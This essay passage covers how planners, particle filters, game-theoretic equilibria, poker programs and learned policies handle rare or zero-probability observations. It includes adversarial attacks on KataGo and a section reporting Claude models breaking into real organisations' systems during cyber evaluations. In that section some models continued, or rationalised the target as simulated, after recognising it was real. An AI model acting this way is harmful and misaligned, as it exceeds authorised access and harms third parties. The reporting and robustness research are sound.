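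Another way to set the ratio is to use a measure of distance between observations. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, have a language model write a POMDP as a program, using a few recorded runs. The program usually predicts exactly one observation for each state, so any small error would give the real observation probability zero. They instead give every real observation a positive probability, proportional to exp(−d/κ), where d is its distance from the predicted observation and κ is a number they choose.

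In their grid games the distance has a natural meaning, since a view with one wrong square is closer to the truth than a view with ten. For the Tiger problem, someone would have to decide whether silence is more like a growl from the left or from the right. The ratio also depends on κ. If the two distances differ by 0.46, it is about 1.6 with κ = 1 and about 99 with κ = 0.1. A smaller κ brings the softened model closer to the original program, but also makes the agent react more strongly to a small difference in distance.

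### Fixed rules for filling the gap

A designer can instead leave the zeros in the model and add a rule for when one of them turns out to be wrong. The code in *Beliefs* returns a uniform belief, which gives every state equal probability. Other simple rules are to keep the old belief, stay at the same controller node, or act at random. The agent can also perform the prediction step of Bayes' rule and skip the correction, which is the proper update for an agent that has received no observation.

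The rules lead to different behaviour in the Tiger problem, depending on when the silence occurs:

| Rule | Silence after one growl from the left | Silence after opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old belief | belief stays at 0.85; listen | belief stays at 0.97; open the right door again |
| Predict but do not correct | belief stays at 0.85; listen | belief becomes 0.5; listen |
| Reset to a uniform belief | belief becomes 0.5; listen | belief becomes 0.5; listen |
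| Stay at the same node | listen | open the right door again |
| Act at random | average reward −30.3 | average reward −30.3 |

Opening a door starts a new round with the tiger behind either door, so opening the same one again has an expected reward of −45. An agent that keeps its old belief or node does this because it ignores the effect of its last action. If the cable stays loose, the agent opens a door at every step and does worse than one that acts at random.

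Prediction without correction does best in this table, but it assumes that silence carries no information about the tiger. If the silence means that someone has moved the tiger, resetting is better. If the tiger hasn't moved, resetting discards the information from the first growl, and the agent needs one extra listen on average. With a permanent fault, the agent keeps listening forever under both rules and loses 1 point a step.

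A uniform belief also depends on how the designer lists the states, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the list divides "tiger left" into "left and awake" and "left and asleep" but has only one entry for the right, a uniform belief puts the tiger on the left with probability two thirds. If the hospital robot instead reset to its starting belief, it would place itself at its dock, wherever it really was.

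All of these rules choose among actions the model contains. An engineered fallback, such as stopping and calling a person, would have to come from outside the model.

### When a particle filter runs out of particles

Exact beliefs take too long to compute when a problem has many states, so programs often use a particle filter. The filter represents the belief as a collection of particles, each a possible state. After an action, it samples a new state for each particle from the transition model. It then weights each particle by the probability that its new state would produce the real observation, and draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. If all the weights are zero, the filter cannot draw a new collection.

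This can happen with observations that the model allows, because a finite collection may contain no particle near the true state. *Counter-Hypothetical Particle Filters for Single Object Pose Tracking* (2023) calls the condition particle deprivation and lists three causes: a poor starting guess, movements that the model doesn't include, and bad luck in the random draws.

The filter may not report an error. Suppose a Tiger filter draws ten particles from a belief of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left. The probability that all ten put the tiger on the left is about 0.74. If they do, every later particle does too, because listening does not move the tiger. If the next ten growls all came from the right, an exact update would make the agent almost certain that the tiger was on the right, but the filter would still give the left a probability of 1. Its weights never reach zero, because a growl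 from the right has a probability of 0.15 when the tiger is on the left.

*Beliefs* illustrates the same loss with a cave explorer who has no lantern and finds his position in a maze by feeling for walls. He assumes that his touch is perfect. While he rests, his filter keeps resampling its particles, and positions drop out by chance until only one is left, possibly the wrong one. When he moves one square east, the walls he feels match none of his particles.

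The usual remedy is particle injection, also called reinvigoration. The filter draws a fraction of its particles from a separate, broader distribution, such as a uniform one over all positions. This makes the belief less accurate. If a Tiger filter with many particles replaced a tenth of them with random ones after each growl, its belief that the tiger is on the left would be 0.915 after two growls from the left, instead of 0.970.

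An adaptive version injects particles only when the observations fit unusually badly. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the mean particle weight, and adds particles when the fast average falls below a set fraction of the slow one. In the explorer's case, with 16 particles and a fraction of one half, the first two contradictory readings add nothing and the third adds about five particles. With the more cautious settings that *Beliefs* lists as recommended, a filter whose particles had always fitted perfectly would need seven readings of weight zero in a row to start adding particles. The delay keeps the filter from overreacting to ordinary noise, but meanwhile the agent acts on a belief that its sensors have contradicted.

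Injection works for the explorer because some squares of the maze have the walls he feels. It does not help with silence in the Tiger problem. The model assigns silence zero probability whichever side the tiger is on, so every injected particle gets a weight of zero.

Users of planning software run into these failures in practice. In *Particle deprivation* (2017), a mailing-list thread about Julia POMDP software, a user reported that all particles kept collapsing into a single terminal state (where the task is over), although the real task had not ended. The user had already set a default action in the planner, but Zachary Sunberg replied that this would not help because the error was in the filter's update. Mykel Kochenderfer suggested more particles or a broader observation and transition model. Of the two, only a broader model would help when an observation has probability zero in every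 state.

Another kind of filter can run forever instead of stopping with an error. It picks a particle, simulates a step and an observation, and keeps the result only if the simulated observation equals the real one. It needs about a million simulations to collect 1,000 particles for an observation with probability 0.001. If the probability is zero, it never collects any, and the version printed in *Beliefs* has no limit on attempts.

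POMCP, a widely used planner introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010), uses simulations both to search ahead at each step and to update its belief. According to *POMP++* (2021), POMCP keeps the particles from simulations whose first observation matches the real one, then adds new ones by sampling from the previous belief and simulating the action. If few or no simulations produced the real observation, the search has little or nothing to start from. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) warns that the new root of the search tree may have a poor belief or not exist. It suggests either running a separate particle filter from the previous belief, which takes a lot of computation, or regularly mixing in particles from the initial belief.

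*POMP++* deals with a robot that searches an unknown building and discovers new places as it goes. Particles drawn from the previous belief are biased towards places the robot already knew about, so the method adds particles spread evenly over the new ones. The original list of states was incomplete, but the robot can add the missing states because its sensors show where the new places are.

Wendland and colleagues encountered belief collapse when they used POMCP as a baseline in two simulated tasks, treating an infected patient and chasing prey. They kept the comparison competitive by giving POMCP the true belief whenever an unseen observation made its belief collapse, but nobody can do this for an agent in real use.

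Even with this help, POMCP performed much worse than policies that SARSOP computed from a well-estimated model, so collapsed beliefs alone do not explain the result. Wendland and colleagues attribute it to POMCP's difficulty with this kind of partial observability. POMCP ran only 1,000 simulations per decision and estimated the value of later steps with random actions, so more simulations might have narrowed the gap. The experiment cannot show how much worse POMCP would have done without this help, because there is no count of how often they replaced the belief.

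Very precise sensors can also cause collapse. Corso, Bigeard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning*, consider a mining company that drills test holes before deciding whether to dig. Each hole reveals the exact ore density at that spot. A randomly generated map of the deposit will almost never match that density exactly, so a strict comparison would give every particle a weight of zero. A common workaround gives more weight to maps whose values are closer to the reading, but this introduces some bias into the belief.

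Corso and colleagues instead trained neural networks to generate maps directly from the record of holes and readings. The networks can produce as many samples as the planner needs, and on this problem they represented the belief more accurately than particle filters did. But they will also produce maps for readings unlike any in their training data, so the belief may be wrong even if it has not collapsed.

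### Zero-probability moves in game theory

Game theorists faced the same problem with moves that a player is never supposed to make. A strategy in game theory, unlike a controller's partial policy, specifies a move for every situation, including those that never arise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But a move after an event with probability zero does not affect the expected payoff, so Nash equilibrium does not restrict it.

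Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a small shop, open a large shop or stay out of a town with one established shop. The owner of that shop learns that someone has entered, but must decide whether to start a price war before learning the size of the new shop. The payoffs are as follows, with the newcomer's first:

| Newcomer | Owner starts a price war | Owner shares the market |
|---|---|---|
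| Opens a small shop | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Opens a large shop | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Stays out | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer stays out because the owner would start a price war. The plan costs the owner nothing, since nobody enters. If someone did enter, a price war would be the better reply only if the owner believed there was at least a two-thirds probability that the new shop was small. The owner can't derive this belief from Bayes' rule, because both kinds of entry have probability zero.

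In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Reinhard Selten supposed that players occasionally make mistakes, as if their hands trembled. Every possible move then has at least a small probability, so every situation can arise and every reply affects the payoff. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero.

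In *Sequential Equilibria* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson made the beliefs explicit. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every point where a player has to move. Each player's strategy must be the best one from each of these points onwards, given the belief there. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of beliefs computed by Bayes' rule from strategies that give every move positive probability.

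Perfect and sequential equilibrium both exclude threats that would be irrational to carry out under any belief. If a price war against a small shop paid the owner 0 instead of 2, sharing would be better against either kind of shop. Staying out for fear of a price war would still be a Nash equilibrium, but neither perfect nor sequential, because the owner would choose to share if entry had any chance of happening.

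With the original payoffs, both concepts allow more than one outcome. Suppose the newcomer opens a small shop by mistake with probability 99e and a large one with probability e. After an entry, the owner then believes the shop is small with probability 0.99, for any e, the same probability as for the agent that heard silence. The owner's best reply is a price war, so the newcomer stays out. In another equilibrium, the newcomer opens a large shop on purpose and the owner shares the market. Both equilibria are perfect and sequential, because the definitions require only that some pattern of small mistakes supports them.

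Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) goes further by requiring that a mistake be much rarer than any other mistake that loses the player less. It doesn't choose between the equilibria here either, because the newcomer loses 1 in a price war with a shop of either size. To choose, one would need to know why newcomers make mistakes, much as the agent would need to know why its microphone goes silent.

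In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the open question matters less. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy receives at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent makes moves that never occur in equilibrium. The strategy may respond poorly to such a move and miss part of the possible gain from the opponent's mistake, but the player's average payoff still won't fall below that value. The guarantee covers only moves included in the game for which the player computed the strategy.

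### Bets that a poker program did not model

This limit matters in no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet almost any number of chips. The usual two-player tournament version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to solve the game directly. Programmers therefore solve a simplified game with a few bet sizes, such as half the pot and the whole pot. If an opponent bets 70% of the pot, the computed strategy doesn't specify a response.

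The traditional remedy is action translation, in which the program treats an unmodelled bet as one it modelled. Rounding to the nearest size is easy to exploit, because a player who bets 74% of the pot gets the reply meant for a bet of 50%. In a simplified case where the bettor has either a certain winner or nothing, the other player should call a bet of x times the pot with probability 1/(1 + x), so that bluffing earns nothing on average. That probability is 0.67 for a bet of half the pot and 0.57 for a bet of 74%, so the program calls too often and the opponent profits by betting strong hands.

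Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013), proposed choosing between the two neighbouring sizes at random. If A and B are the modelled sizes below and above a bet of x, their formula treats the bet as A with probability

[(B − x)(1 + A)] ÷ [(B − A)(1 + x)]

and as B otherwise. For a bet of 0.7 between 0.5 and 1, this gives 0.53. The program then calls with probability 0.53 × 0.67 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 0.59, which equals 1/1.7, the correct figure for the actual bet. Ganzfried and Sandholm derived the formula from this simplified situation, so the match is exact there but not in poker generally.

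Translation also makes the program use the wrong pot size. If a player bets 70 into a pot of 100 and the program calls, the pot is 240. A program that treated the bet as 50 continues with a strategy for a pot of 200, and one that treated it as 100 continues with a strategy for a pot of 300. Further translated bets can add to the error.

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Sandholm, largely avoided translation in the later part of a hand. It started from a precomputed strategy for a simplified game. From the third of the four betting rounds on, it solved a more detailed model of the rest of the hand during play. If the opponent then made a bet outside this model, Libratus added the bet and solved the remaining game again. In the first two rounds, it still rounded unfamiliar bets, but its precomputed strategy covered many bet sizes for those rounds. Overnight, it computed new branches for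 sizes its opponents had used.

To solve the rest of a hand, a program needs some assumption about the opponent's cards. Bayes' rule can't supply one after a bet that the precomputed strategy lacks, because that strategy gives the bet probability zero whatever cards the opponent holds. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a method that does not need this probability. For each hand the opponent could hold, the program estimates how much the hand would have earned with the bets already in the model. It then looks for replies that make the new bet no more profitable than that. In tests on smaller versions of poker, an ideal opponent could win far less against this method than against action translation.

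In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2018) that it won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). The match tested the whole program, so it does not show how much of the margin came from solving again during play. The tests on smaller games are better evidence of that.

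Libratus could add a bet missing from its simplified game because it still had access to the full rules of poker, which define every legal bet and its exact effect on the pot. An agent that hears nothing in the Tiger problem has no equivalent rules to use, so someone must decide what silence could mean before the problem can be solved again.

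## Observations the model makes unlikely

Once a designer gives silence a small positive probability, the Tiger agent has a belief after observing it, and a planner can choose an action. But a rare observation has so little weight in the expected value that a policy can be close to optimal on average and still respond badly to it.

### What epsilon-optimality permits

Let π be a policy whose expected value from the start is within ε of the best possible. A branch is a particular t-step history and everything that can follow it. Let p be the probability, under the nominal model, that π enters the branch, and let the loss L be the value of the best plan from that point on minus the value of following π.

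Now imagine a second policy that copies π everywhere except on this branch, where it follows the best plan. Its value at the start is higher than π's by γᵗ × p × L. No policy can beat π by more than ε, so

L ≤ ε ÷ (γᵗ × p).

A policy can reach this limit if it is optimal everywhere else. If the branch really has probability q and L stays the same, the expected loss at the start is γᵗ × q × L, which can be as large as ε × q/p.

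Suppose the hospital robot's model assigns a probability of 0.0001 per trip to glare that blinds the camera, and its planner guarantees an ε of 0.01 without discounting. The guarantee permits an extra cost of 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100 on a trip with glare, although a normal trip has a cost of 2.25. Later the hospital installs a window, and glare occurs on 5% of trips. The expected extra cost can be 0.05 × 100 = 5 per trip, which is 500 times ε and more than twice the cost of a normal trip.

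With ε and the true probability fixed at these values, the limits depend on p as follows:

| Nominal probability p | Largest permitted loss on the branch | Expected loss if the true probability is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 5 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

The limit on the loss L grows without bound as p approaches zero. When p is zero, the condition γᵗ × p × L ≤ ε becomes 0 ≤ ε, which holds for any L. The size of the rewards also caps the loss. If every plan's total reward lies between −1,000 and 1,000, L cannot exceed 2,000. An ε of 0.01 permits a loss of 2,000 whenever p is 0.000005 or lower, so the guarantee does not restrict the policy at those probabilities.

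Discounting raises the permitted loss for branches that begin late. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a branch that begins after 60 steps, the permitted loss in the glare example rises from 100 to about 2,170. The expected discounted loss at the start is still 5, because discounting offsets the increase. But damage to a robot is just as serious when it happens late, and without the discount the loss would average more than 100 per trip.

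The limit ε applies to the total expected loss across all the branches. If there were 100 equally rare branches, the policy could lose 100 on one of them or 1 on each, but not 100 on each. So if no branch becomes more than, say, twice as likely as the model predicts, and the loss on each branch stays the same, the total expected loss is at most 2ε.

But a modest sensor error can produce a large ratio over many steps. A wrong growl has probability 0.15 in the nominal Tiger model and 0.25 with the worn microphone, so it is 1.67 times as likely as predicted. Ten wrong growls in a row are about 165 times as likely, because the ratio is raised to the tenth power.

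These figures are the worst the guarantee permits, and a particular policy may do much better. A solver may find a good action on a rare branch by chance, or because the branch resembles a common one. An exactly optimal policy has ε = 0 and therefore no loss on any branch with positive probability, but solvers for large problems rarely find one.

Even an exactly optimal action is optimal only under the nominal model's explanation of the rare event. After twenty contradictory growls, for example, listening again has a nominal loss of zero, but only because the model assumes that the microphone works. The assumption that L stays the same can fail for a similar reason. If the model assumes that glare lasts a second, it will underestimate the loss when sunlight causes glare all afternoon.

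### Guarantees that allow for failure

Some theorems explicitly allow very bad behaviour. In *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) study planners that replace the exact belief with C weighted particles. Their fourth theorem concerns an agent that replans at each of D steps and updates its real belief exactly. With enough particles, the agent's expected value from the starting belief is within ε of the optimum.

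The proof divides ε into two halves. The first covers runs in which every estimate the planner makes is accurate to within a small error. The second covers runs in which the random draws make at least one estimate less accurate than that. In those runs, Lim and colleagues write, "an arbitrarily bad policy can be executed", at a loss of up to 2Vmax, where Vmax is the largest possible total reward in absolute value. They choose C so that such runs occur with probability at most ε ÷ (4Vmax) and therefore add at most ε/2 to the expected loss.

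With ε = 1 and Vmax = 1,000, the theorem allows one run in 4,000 to lose 2,000 points, the maximum possible, as long as the average over all runs meets the guarantee. These failures come from the planner's random numbers, so they can occur even if the nominal model is perfect. DESPOT's bound has a similar exception.

Two of the theorem's conditions matter for unlikely observations. One restricts the analysis to beliefs that Bayes' rule can produce from the starting belief, which excludes observations the model rules out. The other sets an upper bound, d, on how much more probable any sequence of observations can be given the true states than it is on average.

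Rare but informative observations make d large. Suppose a fire has probability 0.001 and an alarm sounds in 90% of fires and never otherwise. The alarm's average probability is 0.0009, so it is 1,000 times as probable in a fire as it is on average. In the Tiger problem, this ratio cannot exceed 2 while the agent only listens, because each side starts with probability 0.5. One of the two lower limits on C in the theory grows with the square of d, so by that limit the planner needs 250,000 times as many particles for the alarm as for the growls. It needs more because few of its particles will contain a fire, and only those count after the alarm.

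In simulations, Lim and colleagues' planner got good average results with between 23 and 385 particles, far fewer than the theorem would require. But these tests provide little evidence about rare branches, because each planner had at most 5,000 runs per task, and a branch with probability 0.0001 has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 runs.

### Learned policies have an answer for everything

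Many current policies come from machine learning instead of a planner. A neural network calculates an output from any input in the right format, so it never lacks an entry in the way a controller does. For example, a network trained on the Tiger problem would return an action for silence if a programmer represented silence as a pair of zeros. However, training leaves many of the network's responses untested, and the output does not show which ones.

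When a policy is a trained neural network, its training data largely determines which observations it has learned to act on, as a nominal model would. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error, so an input that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data has one ten-thousandth of the weight in that average. An input that never occurs has no weight, and the network's response to it depends on how the network happens to generalize from other inputs.

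### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a policy by imitation. An expert demonstrates a task, and a network learns to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. When a robot uses the trained policy, a small mistake can put it in a situation that the demonstrations do not contain. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further from the situations in the demonstrations.

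Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded the damage in 2010. Suppose the task has H steps, each step off the expert's path costs 1 point, and the network errs with probability e at each step on the path. In the worst case the robot never gets back. A first mistake at step 1 costs H points, one at step 2 costs H − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

e × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = e × H(H + 1)/2.

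The expected number of steps off the path grows with the square of H, the total number of steps. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e = 0.001, the robot spends on average about 4.9 of 100 steps off the path, and about 18.8 of 200. If it could return to the path immediately after each mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, later developed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to reduce this effect. The procedure is as follows:

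1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learned policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain the policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

The training data then includes the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to, along with the expert's way out of them.

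The expert's advice helps only in states from which the policy can recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, no method that queries the expert can improve on behaviour cloning. With N demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, cloning achieves an expected loss proportional to |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode.

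The result changes if mistakes are recoverable, meaning that one wrong action followed by expert play lowers the score by at most μ points compared with expert play throughout. In that case, *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a bound for DAgger proportional to μ|S|H/N. For a task of 100 steps in which any single mistake loses at most 5 points, μH is 500 and H² is 10,000, so the bound is 20 times smaller. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, μ is as large as H and the bound is no longer smaller.

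Researchers still disagree about how much of DAgger's success in practice comes from this mechanism. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that most experiments in which DAgger beat cloning did not isolate the effect of the loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training. DAgger's benefits might also come from factors other than task length, such as what the network learns to represent.

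A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities such as speeds and angles, and in this setting errors can grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

Suppose a cart drifts back towards its line by itself, its distance from the line shrinking by 10% at each step. The expert leaves the cart alone, and it never gets more than a millimetre from the line. A cloned policy steers away from the line by 20% of the current distance. On the expert's data this error is at most 0.2 millimetres, which is easy to miss. When the policy controls the cart, the distance grows by 10% at each step (it shrinks by 10% and the policy adds 20%), so one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

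If the expert had also demonstrated what to do a metre from the line, the same error would have shown up in training as 20 centimetres. The 2025 paper similarly concludes, more generally, that demonstrations with good coverage prevent errors from compounding even in unstable systems. It also offers preliminary evidence that more complex policies can avoid the problem. Compounding error still limits some robot policies, but its severity depends on the data and the design of the network as well as the length of the task.

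Another partial remedy is to let the network choose a series of actions at once. A robot that carries out 10 actions per decision makes only 10 decisions in 100 steps, so it has fewer chances to react badly to an unfamiliar view. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), designers often justify long series of actions by the need to limit compounding errors. But the robot ignores its sensors between decisions, so it cannot respond to a surprise until the series ends.

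DAgger doesn't remove the dependence on training conditions either. It extends the training data to situations that arise while the learner practises. If the camera never fails during practice, the expert never specifies what the robot should do when the camera fails.

### An opponent that seeks out rare positions

In the glare example, q rose to 5% by accident. An opponent who knows a policy's weak points can push q close to 1. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

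In Go, both players see the whole board without sensor error and a program can follow the rules exactly, so the uncertain part is what the opponent will do. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so positions that it would not bring about are rare in its training. When it searches ahead, it also uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium strategy, which would give KataGo the protection that such strategies have in poker, but its actual training did not get that far.

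Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not see the network's internal numbers. In the games it could only make legal moves. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

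Repeating the training against this protected version produced a different attack. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures all of it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attack still won 72% of 50 games against an unprotected KataGo that examined ten million positions per move. A search of that size takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

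The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo. People can exploit this weakness too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The updated program learned to beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two others.

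In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest attacker. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type that KataGo used. Each defence failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
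|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2023 network) | retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 network) | new, non-cyclic attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 network) | retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 network) | retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
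| Nine rounds of attack and defence | final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games against a modest search but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the 2024 tests, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the network searched 65,536 positions. But training an attacker still took less computation than training its victim. The final attacker in the nine-round series used 26% as much, and the separately trained one used less than 5%.

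Rarity in training is probably part of the explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that faces only its own style of play has little incentive to explore other positions. The vision transformer result makes the type of network a less likely cause, although they don't rule out that a much deeper network would do better.

Rarity can't fully explain KataGo's losses in cyclic positions, since the nine-round defence gave it many such positions to learn from. It learned to handle the variants it had seen but still lost to new ones that look much the same to a person. Adding examples of a rare event may therefore teach a network those examples but not the general rule.

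The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and the results do not establish how well later versions resist attack. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training against a large enough collection of different attacks might make a program fully robust. Producing that collection takes much more computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates do not carry over directly to other systems.

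### A false assumption in a security test

A false statement about a test environment contributed to three real break-ins in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, a model had to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment, had left internet access open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in the incidents. In four of these, Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognizing in its written reasoning that the target was real. Claude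 Mythos 5 noted that uploading a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then took unfamiliar security certificates and the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation and uploaded the package, which ran on 15 real systems. The third model, an internal research version, had already broken in when it concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and cautions that they were not a controlled comparison between models.

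## Whether a plan should cover every situation

The planners described so far save work by leaving situations out of their plans. In the late 1980s, robotics researchers debated the opposite approach of giving the agent a response to every possible situation before it starts.

### Schoppers's universal plans

Standard planners of the time took one starting state and one goal and returned a fixed sequence of actions. If something interfered halfway through, the rest of the sequence could be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed describing a problem by its goal alone. Without a fixed starting state, the planner cannot assume one course of events, so it must prepare a reaction for each anticipated situation. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. It also specifies which conditions the robot must monitor at each moment,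 and the environment's behaviour determines which part the robot uses.

His example was a robot that stacks toy blocks while a baby knocks them down or moves them. A robot with a fixed sequence would put the second block where the first one used to be. A robot with a universal plan detects that the first block is out of place and can react without stopping to plan, because its plan already covers that situation.

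### Ginsberg's counting argument

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that such plans would be far too large. He defined a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. An entry that tells the agent to call a planner therefore does not count. The argument goes as follows:

1. The agent has n yes-or-no sensors, and their current readings are enough to determine the right action.
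2. The sensors are independent, so every combination of readings can occur. This gives 2ⁿ situations.
3. If the agent takes one of a actions in each situation, there are a^(2ⁿ) possible tables. Ginsberg lets the agent take several actions at once, which raises the number to (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ).
4. The agent stores its table as a circuit of gates, each with two inputs. At most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) different circuits have g gates, because there are 16 types of gate and each connection can come from any gate or sensor.
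5. For there to be as many circuits as tables, g has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ.

Suppose an agent has 20 sensors and only one action, so it just decides whether to act. There are then about a million situations and 2^1,048,576 possible tables of decisions. There are at most about 2^24,000 circuits with 1,000 gates, so they can represent fewer than one table in 2^1,000,000. Circuits would need at least 31,000 gates to represent every table with 20 sensors, and about 20 million with 30. Ginsberg used the single-action case to show that rounding does not help. Even if a robot may move 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, deciding whether to move at all can require a huge circuit.

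The count proves that nearly all tables need large circuits, but a useful plan might be one of the rare exceptions. Ginsberg accepted this but replied that Schoppers had not yet shown that real tasks have such plans. He was pessimistic because a good decision can depend on many details. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks over together, place the second one first, or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice may depend on whose baby it is.

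In another of Ginsberg's examples, the task is to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks allow more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nils Nilsson had built a small plan for this task, but it relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg objected that such sensors do much of the planning.

### The replies

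Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, argued that the required table is less complicated than a typical one. He pointed out that the same counting argument applies to every kind of computation, and would show that vision is impossible because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision works because most of these images never occur and the rest have a structure that a program can exploit. Chapman expected the same to be true of choosing actions.

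He supported this with Blockhead, a program that copies a tower of lettered blocks. A circuit of 152 gates makes the decisions. It receives information from a simulated visual system that keeps track of a handful of markers, each pointing at one spot in the scene. Blockhead works like this:

1. Put a marker on any block, move it down to the table, then move it right until no stacks remain. It is now at the bottom of the tower to copy.
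2. Find a block with the same letter for the new tower. If other blocks are on top of it, move them to the table one at a time.
3. Add the block to the new tower and move the first marker up by one block. If it points at empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The circuit needs information only about what is at the markers, so the arrangement of the other blocks does not matter. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which have 45! (about 10⁵⁶) configurations, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them.

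The markers also serve as memory, so Blockhead can act differently on two occasions when its sensor readings are the same. This contradicts Ginsberg's premise that a plan depends only on current readings. The five-node Tiger controller uses memory in the same way.

Blockhead is good evidence against the general claim that a large number of situations requires a large plan, but weaker evidence about real robots. Chapman called both the program and its task trivial, and the visual system read block positions directly from the simulation instead of finding them in an image. All 10⁵⁶ configurations consist of blocks on a table. The circuit has no input that represents a baby, so it could not select an action such as locking one in the bathroom. Chapman conceded that Pengi, the video-game player on which he modelled Blockhead, could not detect some kinds of novel situation.

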